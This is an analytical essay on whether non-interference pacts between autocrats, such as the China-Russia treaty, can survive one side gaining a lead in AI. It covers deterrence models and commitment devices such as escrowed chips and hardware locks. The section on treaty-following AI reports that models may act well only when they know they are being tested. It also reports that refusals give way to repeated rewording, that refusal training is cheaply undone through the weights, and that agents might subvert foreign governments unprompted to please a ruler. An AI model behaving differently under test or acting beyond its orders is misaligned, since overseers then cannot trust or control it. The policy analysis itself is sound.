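China and Russia's friendship treaty has survived a large shift in power between them. In the 2001 treaty, each agreed not to let groups on its soil harm the other's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity. China's economy was then about four times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates, and by 2024 it was more than eight times as large. On the treaty's anniversary in July 2026, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, wrote that it had "withstood the test of time", as quoted in a Chinese state media article, *China, Russia pioneer new major-country relations model* (Wang, 2026).

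Russian counterintelligence officers have been more wary of China. In June 2025 the New York Times published details of an eight-page planning document from Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) that calls China an "enemy". According to *China-Russia-Ukraine* (Ratzan, 2025), the FSB complained that from 2022 on China had tried harder to recruit Russians with ties to the Kremlin, including officials, business figures and specialists, and that hackers linked to the Chinese Communist Party were breaking into companies and government agencies for military secrets. The FSB told its officers to collect data on likely targets from WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Also in June 2025, Russia's defence minister described relations with China as better than ever.

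The FSB approved its programme against Chinese espionage, called Entente-4, three days before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to RBC-Ukraine. The leaked FSB document is undated, probably from late 2023 or early 2024, and may be a draft. Ares Leaks, a cybercrime group, gave it to the newspaper. Six Western intelligence agencies judged it authentic, but International Intrigue's *China Spying on Russia?* points out that Ares Leaks could have obtained it from a hack, a disgruntled Russian or Western spies, who would gain from dividing Russia and China.

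In August 2026, Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reported that a postgraduate student from China had been arrested in Moscow on suspicion of espionage. The arrest alone does not show that Beijing ordered any spying, and Russian courts have heard far more espionage and treason cases since the invasion of Ukraine.

None of this is a known breach of a non-interference pact. Kastner and Wohlforth distinguish subversion, which works through a rival's domestic politics, from espionage and sabotage, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Measure Short of War Review*. Stealing a missile design doesn't affect Putin's hold on power. Recruiting people close to him is more ambiguous, because an agent who reports on the Kremlin now could later help choose his successor.

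The treaty may have lasted for reasons unrelated to its promises. Both governments oppose the United States, Russia relies heavily on Chinese trade, and both countries have nuclear weapons. China also has little to gain from replacing a Russian ruler who already depends on it. The case is therefore encouraging evidence that a pact can survive an economic shift between nuclear powers that share a rival, but the treaty has not yet been tested by a lead that would let China safely change Russia's government.

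### Restraint leaves fewer traces

A list of broken pacts alone would make pacts between autocrats look more fragile than they are, because famous betrayals are easier to study than plots that rulers considered and dropped. The eastern monarchs' partnership survived Prussia's rise. The Gulf states returned to earlier arrangements after breaking them, as did Iran and Iraq. Oxford University Press notes that most knowledge of subversion comes from the Cold War and from large states manipulating small ones, which is a poor guide to pacts between equals.

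Kastner and Wohlforth attribute such restraint between powers of similar strength to fear of escalation and of damage to their reputations, according to Air University Press' review. They also see subversion as flexible. Kastner told Massari that a government can ease off when a rival threatens to retaliate, and that a victim has time to choose its response if its public has not found out. If so, a pact could survive some cheating.

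In the 1870s Bismarck used bribes and a press campaign to encourage the French to keep their republic, because he thought a restored monarchy would be more dangerous to Germany. He succeeded, and Kastner thinks such meddling can forestall a war. Three centuries earlier, Philip II of Spain had backed Catholic uprisings and plots against Elizabeth I of England, and she had supported Dutch rebels against him. Neither got what they wanted, and Philip sent the Armada in 1588. Kastner concludes that war follows when subversion fails and both sides consider the issue a matter of survival.

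Statistical work on rebel groups supports the part of their argument about retaliation. In *Rivalry and State Support of Non-State Armed Groups (NAGs), 1946-2001*, Maoz and San-Akca found that states were more likely to support a rival's rebels when they could manage the risk of retaliation, and that this support made the rivalry more likely to escalate.

But autocrats may also spare each other because they lack the means to interfere. The English Channel made it hard for Philip to attack Elizabeth, and a modern police state with censored media and few legal opposition groups is hard to subvert from outside. It is hard to tell from Kastner and Wohlforth's history whether a ruler held back for lack of means or for fear of escalation. Better AI tools for subversion would supply the means, but the fear of escalation would remain as long as the victim could retaliate.

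## Could a lead in AI put one ruler out of its partners' reach?

The rulers in the historical cases could usually hurt a partner who broke his word. AI might take that power away in either of two ways. It might make A's ruler immune to subversion, so that no plot, bribe or broadcast from abroad could weaken his hold on power. Or it might let A attack B, or threaten to, without suffering serious retaliation, nuclear or otherwise. A ruler can have one protection without the other. Kim Jong Un faces no organised opposition inside North Korea, but he could not attack the United States with impunity. A country with unbeatable armed forces might still have generals who take foreign money.

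If A's ruler becomes immune to subversion, the pact is worthless to A, because he no longer needs B's restraint to protect him. In the cartel example, A received 10 a period under the pact, 16 while it cheated and 4 once B retaliated. If B's subversion has no effect, A keeps receiving 16 for as long as it cheats. B can then keep A in the pact only by retaliating in some other way, such as through trade.

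| Who is immune to subversion | c | d | p | Lowest discount factor at which A keeps the pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ruler | 10 | 16 | 4 | 0.50 |
| A's ruler only | 10 | 16 | 16 | None is high enough |
| A's ruler only, but B's trade retaliation takes 9 a period from A | 10 | 16 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Both rulers | 10 | 10 | 10 | Any, because cheating gains nothing |

Military impunity works differently. If A's ruler still feared plots, he would still want B's restraint, but he could demand it by threatening force instead of offering his own restraint in return. B would keep the pact out of fear, and A's ruler would keep it for as long as it suited him. Trade retaliation would also become ineffective, since A could threaten to attack if B closed a pipeline.

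If both rulers became immune to subversion, neither would have a reason to plot against the other, and the pact would serve little purpose. But they could still bribe each other's officials over trade policy, steal each other's models or fight over territory. Immunity might even make war more likely, because autocrats who lose wars today risk being overthrown by their own officers. The two rulers would also have to become immune at about the same time. If A's ruler became immune years before B's, B would spend those years in the situation described in the second row of the table, and might act beforehand to avoid it.

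### How a small lead could become decisive

The case for a decisive advantage starts with AI that can do AI research. Suppose country A is six months ahead of country B, and such a system triples the pace of progress for whichever country has it. In the six months between A building the system and B building its own, A makes as much progress as it would have made in 18 months at the old pace. B is still six months behind, but the gap between what the two countries' AI can do is three times as wide, and it will grow further if the pace keeps rising.

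According to Delaney, the leading country could use its better AI to interfere with rival AI projects while it built up an economic lead, then an industrial one, and eventually a military one that included new kinds of weapons. But he thinks a country whose AI stayed nearly as good would probably remain a great power, even if the leading country always made each advance first.

A lead in one field might also bring a lead in others. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that leading models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If this continues, the first group to cross one important threshold will also be the first to cross many others.

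*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, considers the extreme case in which one country can disable every rival's armed forces, including nuclear arsenals, with minimal retaliation. It gives a two-in-three chance that the leading AI project will try for this kind of dominance, and only a one-in-four chance that such an attempt avoids a catastrophe for humanity, so the chance of a successful bid is about 17 per cent. These odds are one person's guesses. According to the post, a secret project is also easier to run in a country willing to watch its engineers day and night and restrict whom they talk to. Autocracies would thus have more reason to fear a hidden breakthrough in each other than in an open society.

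In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out two conditions for a decisive military advantage. AI has to improve military power in a sudden leap, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. It also has to prevent a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. Katzke and Futerman accept these conditions for the sake of argument, to show that anyone who believes in them should also regard a race as extremely dangerous. For instance, a government is most likely to lose control of its own AI during a leap that fast, so a ruler who got out of his partners' reach this way might be unable to control the system.

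The military gains may also arrive late. Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mostly on how well they absorb it. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, supply chains, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with each other. An autocrat can overrule some of that disagreement, but he still has to wait for the factories to be built.

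### Why nuclear weapons may keep everyone within reach

Fearon thinks a lead in AI will not overcome nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, he argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape that danger, A would have to destroy all of B's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon considers both unlikely, even with AGI.

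A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. Suppose B keeps 200 weapons in separate places, and A destroys each with 99 per cent reliability. If the failures are independent, A has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all, and on average two survive. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require about 99.95 per cent reliability. A also couldn't know how reliable it was because, as Fearon stresses, nobody can rehearse an operation with thousands of uncertain steps. B could make the strike even harder by adding decoys.

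If A hacked B's command network, it would have to quickly bomb B or overthrow its government, because B would eventually repair the network. B can reduce the risk by physically separating its nuclear systems from other networks and giving its crews printed tables of random codes.

Pruet and colleagues are less confident about submarines, on which Russia and three NATO countries rely for much of their nuclear deterrent. They ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster. Each decade would then bring a century's worth of progress at the old pace, and navies would still be sailing submarines designed before the speedup. Better superconductors might make submarines easier to find, because they can pick up the magnetic trace of a steel hull. AI has shown promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody had confirmed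 a breakthrough by February 2026, when the paper was published. Fearon passes on a colleague's simple suggestion for what to do if sensors could see through the oceans: move the submarines to large lakes. Russia could use Lake Baikal and China could use Qinghai, where no enemy could hunt them.

Missile defence faces even greater obstacles, in Fearon's view. An attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably, send many decoys, and program the targets before launch, leaving no signal to intercept. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb that arrived by another route. A country that feared losing its deterrent could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs, or hide underwater drones near the rival's ports. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American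 missile defence.

Fearon uses North Korea as an example of how little a lead in population, wealth or weapons can achieve against a nuclear-armed state. North Korea's population is 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive. Today its own arsenal deters an invasion, and America's enormous advantage in warheads, troops and wealth has not even forced the Kim family to stop building bombs. If a gap that wide doesn't put the United States out of North Korea's reach, a gap in AI between two large nuclear powers may not put the leader out of the other's reach either.

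Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win, even if it is weaker. This favours a ruler defending his position, since he probably values keeping it more than his partner values removing him.

Delaney takes the possibility of a decisive advantage more seriously, but distinguishes winning from winning with negligible losses. A country with a decisive advantage might still lose trade, divert resources from its own rapid growth, or lose some of its cities to the few dozen warheads it had failed to disable. Delaney reserves the term "overwhelming strategic advantage" for a lead that would prevent these losses as well.

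The cartel model shows how much protection the distinction could give B. If A were certain to replace B's ruler with a friendlier one, the attempt would be worth 142 to A before any losses, compared with 100 for keeping the pact. A would therefore hold back if it expected to lose more than 42. If A counted the destruction of a major city as a loss of 1,000, a 5 per cent chance of losing one would be enough to deter it, even though B can't win a war in this example.

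### What nuclear weapons cannot stop

Fearon admits one large exception. If AI could brainwash or extort a country's leaders or the people who run its nuclear forces, he does not know what anyone could do about it. He is writing about an American race with China, where this may seem remote. It matters more in a non-interference pact, because turning officials against a partner is a kind of subversion, and existing methods can do some of it.

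He also expects AI to worsen mass subversion, which such a pact exists to prevent. AI would help individuals and small groups design better influence campaigns, which spread distrust and make it harder for a society to act together. He thinks AI is more likely to increase division and cynicism than to let anyone make a huge majority believe whatever they want, which he finds fanciful. His evidence comes mainly from more democratic countries, so the damage might be smaller where a ruler censors the media.

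Fearon doubts that governments could do much to limit these campaigns by agreement. Even if A and B kept every promise to each other, exiles, criminals and activists would have the same tools. Some groups would have unclear ties to a government, which would make attribution even harder.

Nuclear weapons do little to fill this gap, because they protect a ruler better against invasion than against subversion. Fearon thinks Kim might plausibly launch missiles if he believed he was losing power, but that threat deters only enemies he could identify in time. A lead in AI is therefore more likely to put a ruler out of reach by protecting him from subversion, to which his partners remain exposed, than by protecting him from war.

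### What surveillance has done for rulers so far

The best evidence on whether AI protects rulers at home concerns facial recognition in China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and three co-authors matched local governments' purchases of the technology with records of protests and other unrest. Governments bought more of it after local unrest. Conditions that usually encourage protest, such as good weather, then led to less unrest in places that had bought more than in places that had bought less.

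Beraja and his co-authors also found that the companies with government contracts went on to develop more new software, for commercial customers as well as for the state, and were more likely to export. Spending on political control may therefore help an autocracy advance in AI, which could make its ruler more secure. If this holds for newer kinds of AI, a leading member of a pact might become both more secure and more advanced while its partners did not.

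The study measured local unrest, so it leaves open whether AI protects a ruler from the threats that a pact mostly concerns. A foreign agency trying to remove him would be more likely to approach a general than to organise a crowd. Street cameras would not have saved Robert Mugabe from his party's military wing. China's leadership was also in no evident danger of falling during the period, so we can't tell how much the cameras added to its chances of survival. The security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried that authoritarian governments would use more advanced AI for pervasive surveillance and to suppress dissent, but this fear about the future doesn't show how well the tools would work.

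AI might let a ruler deal with disloyal officers more directly, by replacing them. Fearon cites a warning by Tom Davidson and two co-authors that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI project could build a workforce of AI systems, and perhaps an army of robots, loyal to one person. A ruler who controlled such a force would no longer need soldiers to obey him, but someone else might control it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system powerful enough to dominate other countries would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, and in an autocracy those controllers might be a few engineers and security officials. A partner that wanted to topple A's ruler could then try to bribe those few people.

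### How wide the gaps are now

Most measurements compare the United States with China. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of what models can do. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, runs its own tests to find which older American model a new Chinese one most resembles. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model, which the Beijing company released in June 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Caixin Global (2026) reports a figure from Stanford University's yearly AI Index. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives each country's share of the computing power in the world's AI clusters.

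| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | From 2023 | Leading Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | China's GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | About 6 months overall, 4 months in hacking |
| Caixin Global | April 2026 | Performance of top Chinese and American models | 2.7% |
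| Segal | May 2025 | Share of computing power | United States 75%, China 15% |

Stanford's figure suggests near parity, but CAISI's does not. One likely reason is that the best models now get almost everything right on some older tests. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57. The second test is more relevant to a non-interference pact, since a member would use such attacks to break into a partner's networks. A ruler who judged his position by a general ranking could badly underestimate what his partner could do to him.

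The gap between the leading AI models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appears to have narrowed a little. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between the best open and closed models from January 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

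However, China may owe part of its position in AI to the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another panel concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. The committees have a political interest in this conclusion, but tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, also distinguish what China could build by itself from what it gets through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage.

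Chinese developers also depend on foreign hardware. Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, usually takes about six months between major releases. It expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A lagging member that copies its partner can therefore seem close behind for years, then fall back quickly when the partner cuts it off.

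In a pact between China and Russia, China would be the leader, but nobody has measured its lead over Russia as carefully. By Segal's figures, all countries other than the United States and China combined have about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and he does not name Russia among the middle-ranking AI powers. Delaney says that Russia, unlike China, cannot compete. But Russia can download a model such as GLM-5.2 and run it on its own machines, so its disadvantage may be much smaller in models than in chips. Chinese companies could, however, stop publishing their best work at any time.

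### Is AI speeding up AI research?

How fast these gaps could widen depends largely on whether AI is already accelerating its own development. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Models without that ability improved by only 6 points a year. The 14-point trend is a straight line, so progress has been fast but has not sped up, though Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend in November 2026. At 14 points a year, a six-month lag amounts to a gap of 7 points. If AI research went three times as fast, the same lag would amount to 21 points.

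Evidence from inside the companies is harder to interpret. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, criticised an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how the company's staff used AI. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size and framing and because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. It added that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it, a possibility missing from Anthropic's argument. By that summer, METR considered it plausible that AI had more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers.

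In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer cited two recent publications as signs that advanced AI may arrive sooner than people had thought. One is METR's independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October. The other is a November update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They base this forecast mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

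Faster progress at an American company does not by itself widen the gap between two autocracies, since both may speed up if they copy American models. The gap would grow if only one had enough chips to run large numbers of AI researchers. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster rate. They note that better algorithms have also driven progress, which would help the country with fewer chips.

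### When a ruler only believes the lead is decisive

The mere prospect of one ruler getting out of reach can cause trouble. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that stability depends less on how close AGI is, or what it will do, than on what decision-makers believe about it. He lists promised capabilities including irresistible weapons, invulnerable defences, explosive economic growth and tools that could reprogram a rival's political system. Even if none of them works, a ruler who expects his partner to have one soon may attack or sabotage the project first.

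In the earlier example, B's ruler attacks A's project if he thinks the chance of a breakthrough is above 20 per cent. If his advisers say 30 per cent and the true figure is 1 per cent, he starts a war to stop something that was very unlikely to happen. Nuclear weapons should reassure him, but only if he agrees with Fearon that AI can't neutralise them. Fearon also warns that countries that fear for their arsenals will race to restore them and may take risks, such as launching missiles they can no longer call back.

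False confidence can do as much harm as false fear. If A's ruler wrongly believes that his AI has made him immune to subversion, he may plot against B and learn too late that B can still hurt him. Autocrats may be especially prone to this mistake, since the officials who built the system have an incentive to tell them that it works. A ruler can also underestimate AI. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, Beijing might not react to a rival's lead until it was too late. The delay would keep the peace for a time but leave one ruler at the other's mercy.

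## Can the leading ruler make a promise of restraint that others believe?

Suppose A's ruler expects his AI to put him out of B's reach but does not want to harm B. He needs B's ruler to believe he means no harm, because a frightened ruler may attack his AI projects first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies the same problem for the United States. It defines restraint as a decision not to threaten rivals' survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy. Its reasoning about incentives also applies to an autocrat, but some of its remedies depend on Congress, and an autocrat has no equivalent.

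Others have two reasons to doubt the leading ruler's promise of restraint. Under the "power shift problem", a penalty that would deter him today may be trivial once he is much richer and stronger. Under the "type shift problem", a ruler who is sincere now may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach, or may hand power to someone who never shared his views.

Friendly statements don't overcome either obstacle, because an insincere ruler can make them just as easily. Regular meetings help a little, since B may notice if A's aims change. Mazarr treats formal pledges between Washington and Beijing as only a baseline, and suggests that the United States also visibly limit how it uses new AI capabilities.

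### A restrained ruler and an aggressive one

Patell and Guest's appendix models the promise as a game:

1. A's ruler is either restrained or aggressive, and only he knows which.
2. He decides how costly a promise to make.
3. B sees the promise and decides whether to attack.
4. If B holds back, A gains a decisive advantage and either keeps the promise or breaks it.

Suppose peace has a payoff of 0 and war lowers each side's payoff by 20. An aggressive ruler gains 100 by bringing down B's regime, a restrained one gains nothing from it, and B loses 100 if its regime falls.

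B cannot infer A's intentions from a large gift. A restrained ruler would give up to 20 to avoid a war. An aggressive one would give up to 120, because peace saves him 20 now and lets him gain 100 later, so he would match any gift a restrained ruler would make. Patell and Guest call this kind of payment a sunk cost. Installment costs, which A must pay in later years whatever it does, are uninformative for the same reason.

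A penalty that applies only to a ruler who breaks the promise works better if it is large enough. The table shows each ruler's payoff when B does not attack.

| Device | Restrained ruler keeps his promise | Aggressive ruler keeps his promise | Aggressive ruler breaks it | What the aggressive ruler does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of reputation worth 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 | Breaks it |
| Loss of reputation worth 120 | 0 | 0 | −20 | Keeps it |
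| Sunk or installment cost of 120 | −120 | −120 | −20 | Breaks it |
| Refundable stake of 120 | 0 | 0 | −20 | Keeps it |

With a penalty of 120, both kinds of ruler make the promise, so B never learns which kind it faces. B doesn't need to know, because both keep the promise. An aggressive ruler would refuse to promise, and so reveal his type, only if he preferred an immediate war to leaving his advantage unused, perhaps because he expected B to catch up.

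If no penalty is large enough to bind an aggressive ruler, B has to rely on A's good intentions. B should then hold back only if the chance that A's ruler turns aggressive before he gains his advantage is at most 20 per cent. This threshold is B's loss from war divided by its loss from defeat. If the ruler has a 3 per cent chance of turning aggressive each year, B can wait at most seven years. A penalty above 100 would restrain an aggressive successor too, unless he valued dominance more than the negotiators had assumed.

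### Stakes that A would forfeit

Damage to a ruler's reputation is unlikely to be such a large penalty on its own. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country benefited. Other states normally punish a state that breaks its promises by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a state with a decisive advantage may no longer need their cooperation.

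In an escrow, A would instead put property at risk by handing valuable assets to a third party, who would return them if A kept its promise and confiscate or destroy them if it didn't. The parties would have to agree on when A gets the assets back, and an aggressive ruler could wait for any fixed date to pass. Patell and Guest suggest that A could instead keep many of its AI chips abroad indefinitely and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if A broke its promise.

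The stake also has to keep pace with A's growth. A stake worth 10 per cent of A's economy today will be worth less than 1 per cent of it after ten years if the economy grows by 30 per cent a year. A could add to the stake as its economy grows, or offer things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as historical treasures. If A is powerful, it might also take the assets back by force, but to do so safely it would have to strike B and the holder at the same time, which is harder than striking B alone.

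Two autocrats would struggle to find a third state to hold the chips. B would have to trust it, and A would have to be unable to intimidate it. If A is about to become more powerful than every other country, there may be no such state. B could hold the chips itself, but it might seize them on a pretext or try to steal the models running on them.

### Taking the option away

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* distinguishes "soft" commitments, which change the incentives for an action, from "hard" ones, which remove it as an option. Patell and Guest call the hard kind foreclosure guarantees. If A could prove that it was unable to bring down B's regime, the character of A's ruler would no longer matter.

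One version is an active shield, a weapon that works only in response to an attack. B would have to be sure that A could not remove the restriction, that shields made up most of A's arsenal, and that neither side could trick them. A simpler rule, such as disabling a missile that enters B's airspace, is easier to check because it depends only on the missile's location. The closest precedent is the electronic lock on a nuclear weapon, which stops an officer from using the weapon without permission but doesn't stop the state from using it.

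Another version would automatically disable some of A's own assets, such as the power supply to its military data centres, if sensors detected an attack by A. Patell and Guest compare this to the "snapback" in the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement. If a member reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. When Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in 2025, Russia and China refused to accept the result, so even an automatic penalty may need governments to carry it out.

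Both devices are designed to prevent open attacks. A non-interference pact also has to prevent bribes, propaganda and payments to plotters, which locks on weapons would not stop.

### AI that refuses to break a treaty

AI developers write model specifications, documents that describe how their systems should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these, so that a system would refuse to help bring down a foreign government. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose AI agents that obey their government except when an order would violate a particular treaty. One of the terms they consider is a ban on helping coups against incumbent governments, which is close to the central promise of a non-interference pact.

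Before acting, such an agent would look for treaty terms that its task might violate and work out what they mean. If the wording was unclear, it could consult rulings by a tribunal attached to the treaty. It would then estimate the chance that the action would violate the treaty and refuse if that chance was above an agreed limit.

These agents might help a ruler who intends to keep his word. An ordinary agent might subvert B without being told to, because it expected this to please the ruler, and B would probably assume that he had ordered it. Agents also have less reason than human officials to fear prosecution or to leak. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines obeyed requests to cheat far more often than people did.

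But present systems are not reliable enough for this job. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in the assumption that an AI can reflect on a legal question and reach a decision about it. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe tests by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which models correctly explained how to identify a rule of customary international law but did not follow that method. A model may also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. If an agent refuses 99 per cent of forbidden orders, an official who keeps rewording his request has an even chance of succeeding within about 69 attempts.

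B would have to check that A's agents had the treaty in their instructions and that nobody had removed it. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A would always have that access. It could also run a secret model or give the job to human spies. Even more simply, A could get around a commitment built into an agent by shutting the agent down, a possibility that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises.

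The promise would also have to hold through each new generation of AI. Patell and Guest consider having every system refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same restriction. They expect this to be extremely difficult, and it would stop engineers from correcting a system that had learned the wrong goal.

An autocrat could also object that he would be giving his security services AI that sometimes disobeyed him to protect a foreign ruler. In a crisis, B might try to paralyse the AI by feeding it false evidence that A's legitimate defences violated the treaty.

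### Chips that enforce the rules

Controls on hardware would apply to any model that ran on it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block forbidden computations. Members of an agreement could set the chips to accept a change in the rules only if every member signed it electronically. A could then leave only by making new chips without the restriction, which would give B time to react.

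Members could use these chips to limit how far any member pulls ahead, for instance by capping the computing power used to train a model. They could also give each other a veto over new training runs, or the power to switch off much of each other's AI. Aarne and Petrie call this a balance-of-power guarantee. A narrower sovereignty guarantee would let A keep its lead but stop it from developing technology that threatened B's survival, such as a way to neutralise B's nuclear weapons.

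Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer the narrower guarantee and laggards the broader one. Negotiators can ban only the dangerous technologies they foresee, and by the time an unforeseen one appears, B may be too weak to insist on new terms. B should therefore ask for limits on A's lead while it still has something to bargain with.

Rivals who distrust each other could each supply one of a chip's two processors and make the chip lock if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors could also test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. But stealing a model may require tampering with only one chip, which they would have a 0.1 per cent chance of catching.

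Aarne and Petrie also model whether two rivals would stay in a broad agreement on AI safety. For example, suppose the existing balance is worth 1 to one rival, A, while winning the race is worth 1.5 and losing it is worth 0. Breaking the agreement restarts the race and brings a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −1. If breaking it first gives A a 75 per cent chance of winning, A expects 0.91 from doing so, which is less than 1, so it stays in. If its chance of winning is above about 81 per cent, it leaves. The agreement is therefore stable between near-equals but breaks down once one member has a large enough lead.

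Automatic enforcement is also dangerous because A could secretly find a way around the restriction and then veto every change to the rules, making it the only member free of them. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies conduct may be more stable, because B could stop complying as soon as it caught A cheating.

Hardware is also better suited to limiting A's lead than to stopping subversion. Aarne and Petrie observe that whether a use is malicious often depends on what someone does with the result, which a chip cannot detect. The same computation could produce an advertisement or a forged order to B's generals. The technology also isn't ready, and Patell and Guest cite a 2025 estimate that it might take several years to develop.

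### Rules that nobody can change

A permanent restriction is the most reassuring kind because it would also bind A's later rulers, but it could be the most harmful too. In *AGI and lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could make it possible to preserve a set of goals and run institutions that pursue them for millions of years. Patell and Guest cite this work in warning that a technique for locking in respect for sovereignty could also lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

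A non-interference treaty between autocrats might count shelter for exiles, critical broadcasts and support for peaceful opposition as interference, as the Gulf agreements did. If AI enforced those terms forever, it would help protect both regimes from their own people, and the treaty would still bind a later government that wanted to help dissidents abroad.

Commitments made through AI could harm the rulers too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that they can prevent anyone from correcting a mistake in a crisis, and can enable extortion. For example, if A would automatically lose its data centres after an attack on B, a third country might fake such an attack.

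Rules with an expiry date would reduce these dangers, but B would worry about what happens after the rules expire. A ten-year restriction is most useful if B can expect to catch up or improve its defences in that time. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow some basic uses, whatever the members decided later, and that the rules might prevent members from adding certain abusive ones. They are unsure whether the second is technically feasible.

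### When the promise comes from an autocrat

Patell and Guest propose backing an American promise of restraint by appointing officials known for restraint and giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. Even a US president can limit notice of a covert operation to eight senior members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances, and an autocrat has no independent legislature to notify.

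The leading ruler may still answer to generals, security chiefs and senior party members. They can punish him for a foreign policy failure if they can organise without his knowledge and expect to keep their positions after he falls. Khrushchev did not control the KGB, and his colleagues secured its cooperation before removing him in 1964. Data on military disputes suggest that most kinds of autocracy can make threats as believable as a democracy's. The exceptions include regimes built around one man, who can watch his colleagues and replace them at will.

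*Credible Autocracies* (Perry, 2021) found that party-dominated regimes come into conflict with each other about as often as democracies do. The political scientists Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez likewise found single-party regimes more cooperative than other autocracies. A ruler's promise is therefore probably more credible if his party can remove him.

However, colleagues who would punish a ruler for a failed threat might welcome a broken promise that gave them control of a rival. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) that concluded that the fear of punishment can make assurances credible as well as threats. If a ruler had a decisive advantage, that fear would have to outweigh a much greater temptation than it does in an ordinary dispute.

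The record of alliances is less encouraging for an uneven pact. Brett Ashley Leeds, another political scientist, studied alliances in wartime between 1816 and 1944 and found that major powers and non-democracies were more likely to break their commitments, as were states whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed. The leading member of this pact would be a non-democratic major power whose strength had changed dramatically. But its promise would be easier to keep than an ally's, because it would only have to leave its partner alone rather than go to war.

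In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik studies a similar problem inside a dictatorship. A dictator shares power with allies but can use his position to take more of it, and they try to deter him by threatening a coup. This threat restrains him in a contested dictatorship, but in an established one he has become too strong for his allies to threaten credibly.

An example with invented numbers shows how the dictator could outgrow his allies. Suppose loyalty is worth 50 to the allies, a successful coup is worth 100 and a failed one −60. If a coup initially has a 60 per cent chance of success, attempting one is worth 36, so they stay loyal. Each time the dictator takes a little more power, loyalty becomes worth 5 less and the coup's chance of success falls by five percentage points. After five steps, loyalty is worth 25 and attempting a coup is worth −4. Loyalty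 is worth more than a coup at every step, but the allies would have been better off attempting a coup at the start, when it was worth 36, than staying loyal and ending up with 25.

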